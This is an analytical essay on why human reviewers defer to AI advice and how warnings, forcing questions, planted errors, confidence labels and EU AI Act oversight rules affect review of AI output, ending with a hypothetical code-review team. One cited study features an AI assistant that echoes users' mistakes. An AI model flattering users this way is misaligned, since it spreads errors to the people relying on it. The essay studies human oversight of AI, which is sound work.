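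All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones. Participants in this group also read that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

This instruction changed very little. The cautioned group accepted 76.8% of the advice and the other group 77.8%. When the advice differed from their own earlier answer, both groups switched to it about 61% of the time. (One published table gives 39%, but its columns must be reversed, because so few switches could not produce the acceptance rates.)

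Advice raised participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the uncautioned group. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction made performance worse, but the plausible ranges for those two figures overlap heavily. The harm is clearer when the advice was right, because the cautioned group gained 0.13 less from it. When the advice was wrong, the cautioned group lost perhaps 0.07 less, a difference compatible with zero. Results were better with the instruction in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes.

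A downside of this kind is to be expected. Participants working alone had an average sensitivity of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers for someone with no bias towards either category. When the AI disagreed with them, it was right 66% of the time, even with the bad blocks included, so anyone who became more suspicious of all its advice would mostly have rejected correct answers.

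Participants also rated their trust and distrust five times. In their results and conclusion, Peters and Scharlau report that trust fell and distrust rose at the third rating, just after the block with 45% accuracy. In their abstract, they describe the opposite change. The published coefficients (+0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust) also indicate the opposite change if one applies the weights listed beside them. The direction of the change is therefore uncertain.

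The instruction had no clear effect on either rating, which is the more important result for the prediction about automatic deference. On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.17 points higher without the instruction, with a plausible range from 0.12 lower to 0.46 higher. The instruction seems to have created little extra doubt, so the experiments can't show whether extra doubt would have changed what people accepted. Participants who reported more trust did accept more advice (a correlation of 0.37), but their decisions may have influenced their ratings.

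### Warnings about errors that people could see

The most encouraging results come from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In three experiments, participants who were not clinicians diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue showed more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with an AI system's recommendations and then 25 without them. The biased AI was wrong about all 10 samples with one particular mix of cells, such as 60% dark and 40% light, and right about the other 50.

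The first experiment involved 175 university students. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the ten critical samples, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither. What participants had read accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the error rate than the accuracy, but the groups that read about the error rate and the accuracy did not differ significantly.

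In the second experiment, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The warned group followed 17% of the AI's errors, compared with 30% in the unwarned group, an effect about the same size as in the first experiment. After the AI was switched off, the unwarned group still made the AI's mistake on 28% of the critical samples, twice as often as the warned group.

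The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never received recommendations. The results were much less favourable to the warning:

| Group | Errors on critical samples with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the last phase, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, and this is the relevant comparison for judging the warning. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people from acquiring the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. A rough pooling of the second and third experiments suggests that the warning reduced errors by about 9 percentage points (give or take 7) while the AI was on and by about 12 (give or take 6) afterwards. The warning probably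 helped, but warned people in the third experiment still made eight times as many of these errors as people who had no AI.

Participants had apparently learned from the AI to see certain samples as healthy or diseased, and they kept applying what they had learned after it was turned off. The errors they made then were not deference, because the AI was no longer giving advice.

In the third experiment, people who had read the warning reported almost the same trust in medical AI (6.24 out of 9) as people who had not (6.31). If the warning had an effect, it changed decisions and not stated opinions, which is the reverse of what we would expect if deference were automatic. Participants estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but still accepted about a third of errors that they could easily have seen. Many may not have checked, because the AI was usually right and the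 online participants earned about £1.30 for completing the task.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

ChatGPT displays a permanent notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases written to fit two diagnoses equally well, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when they saw the notice and 15.3% when they did not.

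The warning may have made little difference because the students were already so reluctant to change their minds. The result is also imprecise. If the rate without the warning is 15.3%, the confidence interval allows for a rate with it of about 8% to 32%. And because the cases were ambiguous, there is no way to tell whether students should have taken the advice more or less often.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer and two other changes to AI advice on 400 people online. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice. Others saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted, or saw only the model's reasoning and had to work out the final answer from it. These measures generally made people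 rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions.

The difference between the tasks makes sense if a disclaimer prompts people to check. Readers can recheck an argument and find the flaw, but they can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, at the start, and suggest that a disclaimer may work better if it stays in view.

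### Random advice about whether to fire

An earlier study from the University of California, Merced, does not prove that warnings fail, though it is easy to read that way. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 students and then 423 people online played the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw eight aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. They then had to remember how one of the pictures had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

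When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their decisions about whether to fire went against their first identification about as often (62% and 67%). Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. In the press release *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, Murray describes this as two-thirds of people changing their minds, but the figures are percentages of disagreements, not of people.

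The robot told every participant that it could make mistakes, so the experiments can't show whether people would have followed it even more often without that warning. Participants were open about their trust in the robot. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They were also more likely to change their answers when they were unsure. Their average confidence was about 50 out of 100 in answers they later reversed, compared with about 66 in answers they kept. They never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing. Most of this looks like reasoned reliance on the robot, based on a false belief about its ability.

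### Doubting a source but using what it says

Research on misinformation does show the pattern that automatic deference predicts. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 participants. People read a one-sided article by ChatGPT arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word passage about how AI systems reproduce human biases and make things up. The passage lowered their stated trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views about tax. ChatGPT's own disclaimer affected neither stated trust nor the article's influence.

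This still isn't good evidence of hidden trust in AI, because the article was no more persuasive under ChatGPT's name than under a human author's. Readers seem to have responded to the argument, which they could find convincing without trusting its author. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence, and combining a correction with the passage about AI eliminated that influence.

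*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) came closer to the case that Gendler's theory requires, in which people believe that the particular thing in front of them is false. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a video of a stranger confessing either to taking a bribe or, as a vegan influencer, to eating meat. Many of the videos were deepfakes, or AI fabrications, and some participants read a warning about this first. Among those who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% still cited its content as a reason to think the person guilty. When noise obscured the confession to bribery, only 10% to 12% of viewers did so.

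This is not clearly alief, because Clark and Lewandowsky counted "maybe yes" as agreement that the video was fake, and someone who thinks a confession may be fake can reasonably think the speaker may be guilty. The people and their misdeeds were also fictional, so participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out such explanations. A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, again found that a specific warning was only partly effective. Even combined with a voiceover attacking the witness's credibility, it removed only about half of a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt.

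Few of these studies recorded both what people said and what they did. The next table compares results from four that recorded both. In the deepfake experiment, participants rated fakeness and guilt on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Study | What some participants read | Stated doubt | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to stay cautious | No clear change | No clear change |
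| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | General warning | No clear change | Slightly lower with the AI on, lower afterwards |
| Spearing and colleagues | Passage on AI's flaws | Rose | No significant change |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | "Deepfakes exist" | Fakeness unchanged (0.3 and 0.2) | Guilt fell from 2.1 to 0.7 |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | "This video is a deepfake" | Fakeness rose from 0.3 to 1.9 | Guilt fell from 2.1 to 0.6 |

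Only the passage on AI's flaws changed what people said without changing what they relied on. The generic deepfake warning affected their reliance but not their stated opinions. Evidently, either opinions or decisions can change without the other, so a gap between them is not enough to tell which is automatic.

### Training in AI literacy

Longer training has had limited effects so far, and many trials measure something other than whether people catch errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did an exercise in which they played a language model in training. They scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but trust fell by about 0.4 points in both groups. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues), a trial with 592 Australian adults, mainly measured whether short lessons changed people's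 intention to ask ChatGPT health questions. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) examined behaviour and found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained 60 people to write better prompts. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant that tended to echo their mistakes. After the training, the assistant copied fewer of their wrong rankings, but errors still spread through the conversations. The training thus improved the advice people received, which is useful but different from making them better at rejecting bad advice.

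All the physicians in the trial in Pakistan had taken a course of this kind, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without one.

### Why some warnings help more than others

A warning's effect depends partly on how much it tells people about where to look for errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle false statements by AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that they relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations without such cues made people rely more on both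 right and wrong answers.

A general warning doesn't help a reviewer tell good advice from bad. It can only make her look harder or become stricter. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and she accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If a warning makes her stricter without changing how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, she might accept 80% and 33%. She would then catch three or four more errors but also reject eight more right answers. This is worthwhile only if accepting an error does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That may well be true in cancer screening, but not when the AI is suggesting variable names.

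*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* seems to show a shift of this kind. Participants who read that at least one of the videos was a deepfake often suspected the real ones too. Nearly half judged more than one video to be fake, and only 22% picked out the single deepfake.

People's ability to recognise errors also matters. Peters and Scharlau's participants were often wrong when they worked alone, so caution did little to help them spot errors. Vicente and Matute's participants could classify the critical samples almost perfectly, which may be why a warning sometimes helped them. The warning's weak effect in the third experiment suggests that people also have to use that ability.

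These findings may not apply to expert reviewers, because nearly all the participants in the trials of warnings were laypeople. The closest to professionals were the medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' study. A radiologist can recognise more of the software's errors than a layperson, so a warning might help her more. But she may already know that the software makes mistakes, and so learn nothing new from a general warning.

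If a warning lowered experts' stated trust but left their decisions unchanged, that alone would not show alief. Suppose a warning convinces the radiologist from the earlier examples that her software is right 80% of the time, rather than the 90% she had assumed. The chance that it is right when they disagree drops from 75% to 57%. She now trusts it less and would say so, but she should still accept its answer whenever she has nothing else to go on.

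## Designing human review of AI output

Hospitals and software companies have to organise review now, before psychologists agree on why reviewers defer to AI. The cause still matters, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

| Cause of deference | Remedy it calls for | What would probably not help |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic favourable attitude to AI | Remove or change the cues that trigger it, and practise a different response | Telling reviewers the error rate |
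| Saving effort | More time per case, and rewards for accuracy | Teaching reviewers to spot errors they never look for |
| Inattention | Fewer and more varied decisions, and no default of approval | Trying to change reviewers' opinion of AI |
| Anchoring on the AI's answer | Hide the answer until the reviewer has one | Removing the label "AI" |
| Fear of blame | Make overriding the AI no riskier than accepting its answer | More practice at finding errors |
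| Reasoned reliance | Accurate figures on when the system and the reviewer are right | A general instruction to be sceptical |

If a radiologist overestimates the software because nobody has told her how well it has performed, she needs that information. Practising a new response to the software would do little for her.

A few measures should help regardless of why reviewers miss errors. If reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer, they have to do some checking, and the answer cannot anchor them or trigger a feeling of trust while they do it. Giving reviewers fewer decisions leaves them more time and attention for each. Employers can plant errors in the queue to measure how many get through. Limiting what approved output can do, such as by requiring a trial period before a code change reaches every customer, reduces the harm from errors that everyone misses.

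### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. In their last experiment, 86 online participants judged 40 pairs without help and 40 with the AI's answer beside the photographs. For another 40, they answered first, and only if the AI disagreed did they see its answer and get a chance to change theirs. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often.

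Converted from percentages, the errors in 1,000 decisions were:

| Type of error | AI's answer shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right | 56 | 40 |
| Participant accepted wrong advice after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Participant made the AI's error alone, so saw no advice | Does not apply | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Answering first more than halved the number of times participants accepted wrong advice that they saw. But in 19 cases they made the AI's mistake on their own, and because the two answers matched, nothing prompted them to look again. In total, participants missed 28 of the AI's 75 errors, compared with 21 when its answer was visible from the start. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two procedures, but participants were significantly worse at catching the AI's errors when they answered first, which is a serious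 drawback if catching those errors is their whole job.

People who have already committed to an answer may also reject good advice. In Kokje and colleagues' study, participants who had answered wrongly kept their answer 41% of the time when the AI contradicted them. The researchers describe this as a drawback of having people answer first, but participants still made fewer errors by rejecting good advice than when they saw the advice from the start (40 instead of 56). Other reviewers could reject good advice much more often. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study also answered first, and they corrected only a tenth of their errors after seeing the right answer.

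In another of the face-matching experiments, 80 participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer. They asked for it on 27% of pairs, apparently when they were unsure, and then followed it more often than advice that appeared automatically. Having this choice did not improve their overall accuracy either.

All these participants were laypeople, and the AI made only three errors in each set of 40 pairs. Still, the results suggest that having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer makes most sense where they are good at the task and a wrong approval does great harm. The results also suggest that employers should have a second person check a sample of the cases where reviewer and AI agree, since both may have made the same error.

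### Questions that interrupt the reviewer

Cognitive forcing functions make people stop and reason before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used them long before anyone applied them to AI, in checklists and in pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several on people making decisions about nutrition with an AI that was sometimes wrong. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's explanation alone, but people disliked the most effective ones. Kokje and colleagues point out that the published results combine several designs, so it is hard to tell which worked.

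Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan. The 214 participants did writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews, and the AI produced a plan and a draft for each task. Before reading the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants then judged whether the draft was ready to use.

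The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it did not make the task feel more demanding. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful, so an employer who chose between the two by asking reviewers would probably pick the less effective one. The assumptions question may work better because a reviewer can compare an assumption with the original request, while a reviewer who imagines a different step may elaborate on the AI's plan without doubting it.

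Jovchevski and colleagues favour software that questions the reviewer, called a Reflection Machine. It might ask a doctor what else could explain the symptoms, or point out that a patient is unusual. They recommend it only for tasks without severe time pressure. They answer the objection that doctors might also defer to the machine by saying that it prompts thought and does not supply facts. This is only partly convincing, because a question about one part of a scan directs attention there. Airport screeners in Huegli and colleagues' experiment missed knives after an alarm drew their attention to another part of the bag.

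A reviewer who is asked to name an assumption sixty times a day will soon have a stock answer, so it is better to ask only about cases where an error would have serious consequences.

### The effort of rejecting

Many review systems make it harder to reject AI output than to approve it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 2,784 online workers, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than workers who did not have to. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

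This suggests removing the extra work before paying people to do it. A radiologist could mark a finding as doubtful with one click and leave the explanation to a colleague who handles disputed cases. The main drawback is that this takes up the colleague's time, and some reviewers will use the button to pass on cases they should settle themselves.

Jovchevski and colleagues observe that if people must explain at length why they departed from a system's recommendation, disagreeing becomes burdensome and eventually rare. A hospital could instead require doctors to give a short reason for a random sample of their decisions, whether or not they accepted the software's answer.

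Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which accountability reduced both kinds of automation bias, but only when people were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Managers who judge reviewers by the number of cases they finish should not expect that benefit.

### Displayed confidence

If an AI system could flag its doubtful answers, reviewers could spend their time on those. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that half were right. The confidence label matched the answer on eight puzzles (high if right, low if wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

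Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label matched whether it was right, and by about 2 when the label did not match. Participants were more likely to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and often rejected right advice labelled low confidence, even though the high and low labels matched only 8 times out of 15, barely better than chance.

The 20-point gain is also larger than a real system could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues called the labels calibrated when the AI was never both confident and wrong. Usually, a system is called calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, so one in five of those answers is still wrong. And because every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, some of the difference may have come from the puzzles.

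An AI's high confidence does not always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people's ratings of whether someone was lying differed more from an AI's verdict when the AI was more confident. When a less accurate AI judged that someone was lying, the average gap grew from about 6 points to 40 as its confidence rose. Some of that growth is arithmetical, because even a person who always chose the middle of the scale would be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But accusations produced larger gaps than equally confident verdicts of honesty, so the effect of displayed confidence may depend on the verdict.

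Before showing reviewers confidence labels, an employer should check the labels against past cases. If 30 of the last 200 answers marked "high confidence" were wrong, reviewers should see "right 85% of the time" next to the label. The check takes a few days' work and has to be repeated after each major update. These figures are useful to reviewers who have good reasons to defer to the AI but misjudge how often it is right, and less useful to reviewers who are too tired to read them.

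### Changing cues and rehearsing responses

If reviewers have an automatic trust in AI, Gendler's account of alief suggests that one way to deal with it is to remove whatever triggers it. Gendler doubts that she could cross a glass bridge over a chasm without closing her eyes. Closing them would remove the sight that causes her fear. The equivalent for an engineer would be to read the code before seeing the coding agent's fluent summary.

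Cues can also be useful. Gendler's example is a watch set five minutes fast, which makes its owner hurry even though the owner knows the right time. An employer might print AI output in a rough typeface with "unchecked draft" across the top. Reviewers would know that the typeface proves nothing, but it might still make them less ready to approve the output, though they might stop noticing it within a week.

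The other way is practice. Gendler agrees with Aristotle that we must work to bring our habits into line with what we believe on reflection. An engineer could start with an if-then plan, such as "if a change affects user permissions, I will open the tests before I read the summary." This ties a particular response to something the engineer is bound to see, whereas a general resolution to be careful has to be remembered at the right moment. The engineer could then rehearse the plan on old changes, some with bugs and some without, to build a habit of checking the tests rather than of rejecting the change.

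Gendler's remarks explain how such training might work, but they are not evidence that it helps reviewers catch more errors. The procedures for changing implicit scores that Forscher and colleagues reviewed barely changed behaviour, which is some reason for doubt. The new habit can also become empty, as when an engineer opens the tests but doesn't read them. Still, rehearsal takes perhaps an hour a month, so it is worth trying if the employer judges it by the errors that reviewers catch.

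### Planting known errors

Airports add artificial threats to the X-ray images that their screeners see. Other employers could similarly insert errors at random into reviewers' queues, record which ones the reviewers caught, and tell them the result soon afterwards. This would give reviewers feedback they seldom get otherwise and make errors less rare, which may keep people alert. It would also let employers calculate the share of inserted errors that reviewers catch.

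Suppose reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted errors. The 95% Wilson interval for their true catch rate is about 52% to 71%. If the employer instead surveyed 100 reviewers and found that 62 distrusted the AI, it would still not know how many errors the reviewers caught.

The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If the same reviewers found 31 real errors in that period, there were probably about 31 / 0.62 = 50, of which they missed 19. Using the ends of the interval instead of 0.62 gives a range of 13 to 29 missed errors. These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

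Planted errors test reviewers better when they are copied from the AI's past failures than when they are obvious. Kokje and colleagues checked their participants' attention by showing them a man and a woman with the AI's verdict that they were the same person. Across three experiments, they excluded only two people for failing these checks. Yet in the last experiment, participants who saw the AI's answers from the start accepted 28% of its genuine errors. Catching an obvious error shows that a reviewer is paying attention, but it is little evidence that they will catch the AI's real mistakes.

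The employer should also include output that it knows to be sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should be careful about judging individuals. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to justify a reprimand or a promotion.

Planting errors takes time from real work, and reviewers may resent it as a trap unless they know about the programme and see it lead to better conditions. The worst risk is that a planted error ends up in real use. A hospital would have to use old or simulated scans so that no patient could receive a false result, and a software company would have to block planted changes automatically after review.

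### Choosing the reviewers

Beck and colleagues provide some support for appointing reviewers who already distrust AI. They asked workers about their attitudes to AI a week before the task, so the answers could not have been excuses for their performance. Sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did.

But these workers checked only ten figures each, and for half the workers the first three were all wrong. A person who rejects more outputs will usually be right more often when at least three in ten are wrong, but will mostly be rejecting good work when only one in a hundred is wrong. On a different task, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic link between people's attitudes to AI and their ability to recognise text that AI had written. Applicants would also claim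 to be sceptical once they knew an employer preferred sceptics.

Expertise seems to help reviewers catch AI errors, though not enough. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a comparison of tutors and online workers on teaching decisions, the tutors accepted 66% of the AI's wrong labels and the online workers accepted about 76%.

Employers hiring reviewers should test how well applicants catch errors in a sample of real work that includes some correct output. This takes longer than a questionnaire, but it measures the ability the job requires and shows whether sceptics' doubts help them review.

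Implicit tests should not be used to select or certify reviewers. One person's score is too imprecise, and psychologists still dispute how well such scores predict behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that researchers understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, which a test of associations does not measure. A radiologist could have a neutral score and still overlook tumours at the end of a long shift, so certifying her on that score would falsely reassure patients.

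### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some employers to address automation bias. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first named in any EU law.

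The duty does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and criminal proceedings, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were largely cosmetic and only bought time.

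Making overseers aware of automation bias may not change their behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just tell overseers that the bias exists, and experiments on warnings give little reason to think this would be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective, it should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

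Providers, however, do not control many of the causes of automation bias. They design the screen and write the instructions, but the hospital or agency that uses the system determines how many cases each person reviews and how tired they are. A separate article requires users to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it should still cover the causes that users control. They also warn that providers might protect themselves by encouraging overseers to reject too much, which would harm users and the people affected by the decisions.

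Enforcement will be difficult too. A single bad decision rarely proves bias, so courts would probably have to rely on experts who examine records such as the time spent on each decision. Planted errors could supply better evidence because they provide many decisions with known right answers, but they would not work for tasks where people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a provider's test if the threshold is 80%, yet an employer may look at the same figures and judge the process fair.

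Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control. This requirement changes the review procedure, not just what reviewers know, and it will work much better if the second reviewer cannot see the first one's verdict.

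### A team that reviews AI-written code

At a hypothetical payments company, ten engineers review 400 changes a week from coding agents. Each engineer spends eight hours a week on this, or 12 minutes per change. They approve 94% of the changes, although most of the engineers say they don't trust the agents. Article 14 probably does not cover an ordinary coding agent, so the company can design the review process as it likes.

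The team starts with four weeks of measurement, planting 25 bugs a week, copied from its own past failures, along with 25 changes it knows are sound. Software randomly assigns each bug to the first or second half of an engineer's daily queue and keeps it from reaching the product. The engineers know about the programme but not which changes are planted.

The engineers catch 62 of the 100 bugs and reject 6 of the 100 sound changes. They catch 40 of the 50 bugs in the first half of the queue but only 22 of 50 in the second, a drop of 36 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18, so queue length is part of the problem. Tired engineers may be inattentive, or they may be worse at resisting an automatic tendency to approve, but the remedy is the same in both cases.

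The team could also look for hidden trust in AI by attributing half of the bugs to a human colleague, provided the engineers had agreed in advance that some labels would be false. Suppose they caught 30 of 50 bugs labelled "AI" and 32 of 50 labelled "colleague". That gap of four percentage points would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The team would need about 2,300 bugs under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, which would take more than three years at 25 bugs a week. A small team therefore can't establish whether its engineers automatically trust AI, and should prefer remedies that work whether or not they do.

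About 80 changes a week affect payments, permissions or the customer database. Engineers now review these first each day and spend 40 minutes on each. A second engineer, who cannot see the first verdict, also reviews one in ten of them in case the first engineer and the agent made the same mistake. This takes about 59 of the team's 80 hours and leaves about four minutes for each of the other 320 changes, which rely more on automated tests.

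The engineer spends the first five of the 40 minutes reading the original request and noting which parts of the code should change and what could go wrong, since no engineer can write a whole change independently before reading the agent's version. The engineer then sees the code, and sees the agent's summary last. When an agent proposes a plan for risky work, the engineer also has to name one assumption in the plan, such as that every customer has only one account.

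The team no longer requires engineers to explain a rejection in writing. Engineers who don't understand a change can return it with one click, and the agent has to split it into smaller parts. The screen now shows the record for that type of change instead of the agent's confidence. For example, it might show that 12 of the last 80 database changes needed a later repair. Once a month, the engineers practice their if-then plans on ten old changes, half of which are sound.

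To test the new procedure, the team applies it to a random half of the risky changes and keeps planting bugs in both halves. The team needs about 200 planted bugs under each procedure, or 16 weeks of testing, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 62% to 75%. It also tracks how often engineers reject sound changes, because if that rate rises from 6% to 20%, they may only have become stricter, not better at finding bugs.

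Even at a 75% catch rate, the reviewer would miss one planted bug in four. The company therefore releases each payments change to 1% of its customers first and makes sure an engineer can undo it in one step.
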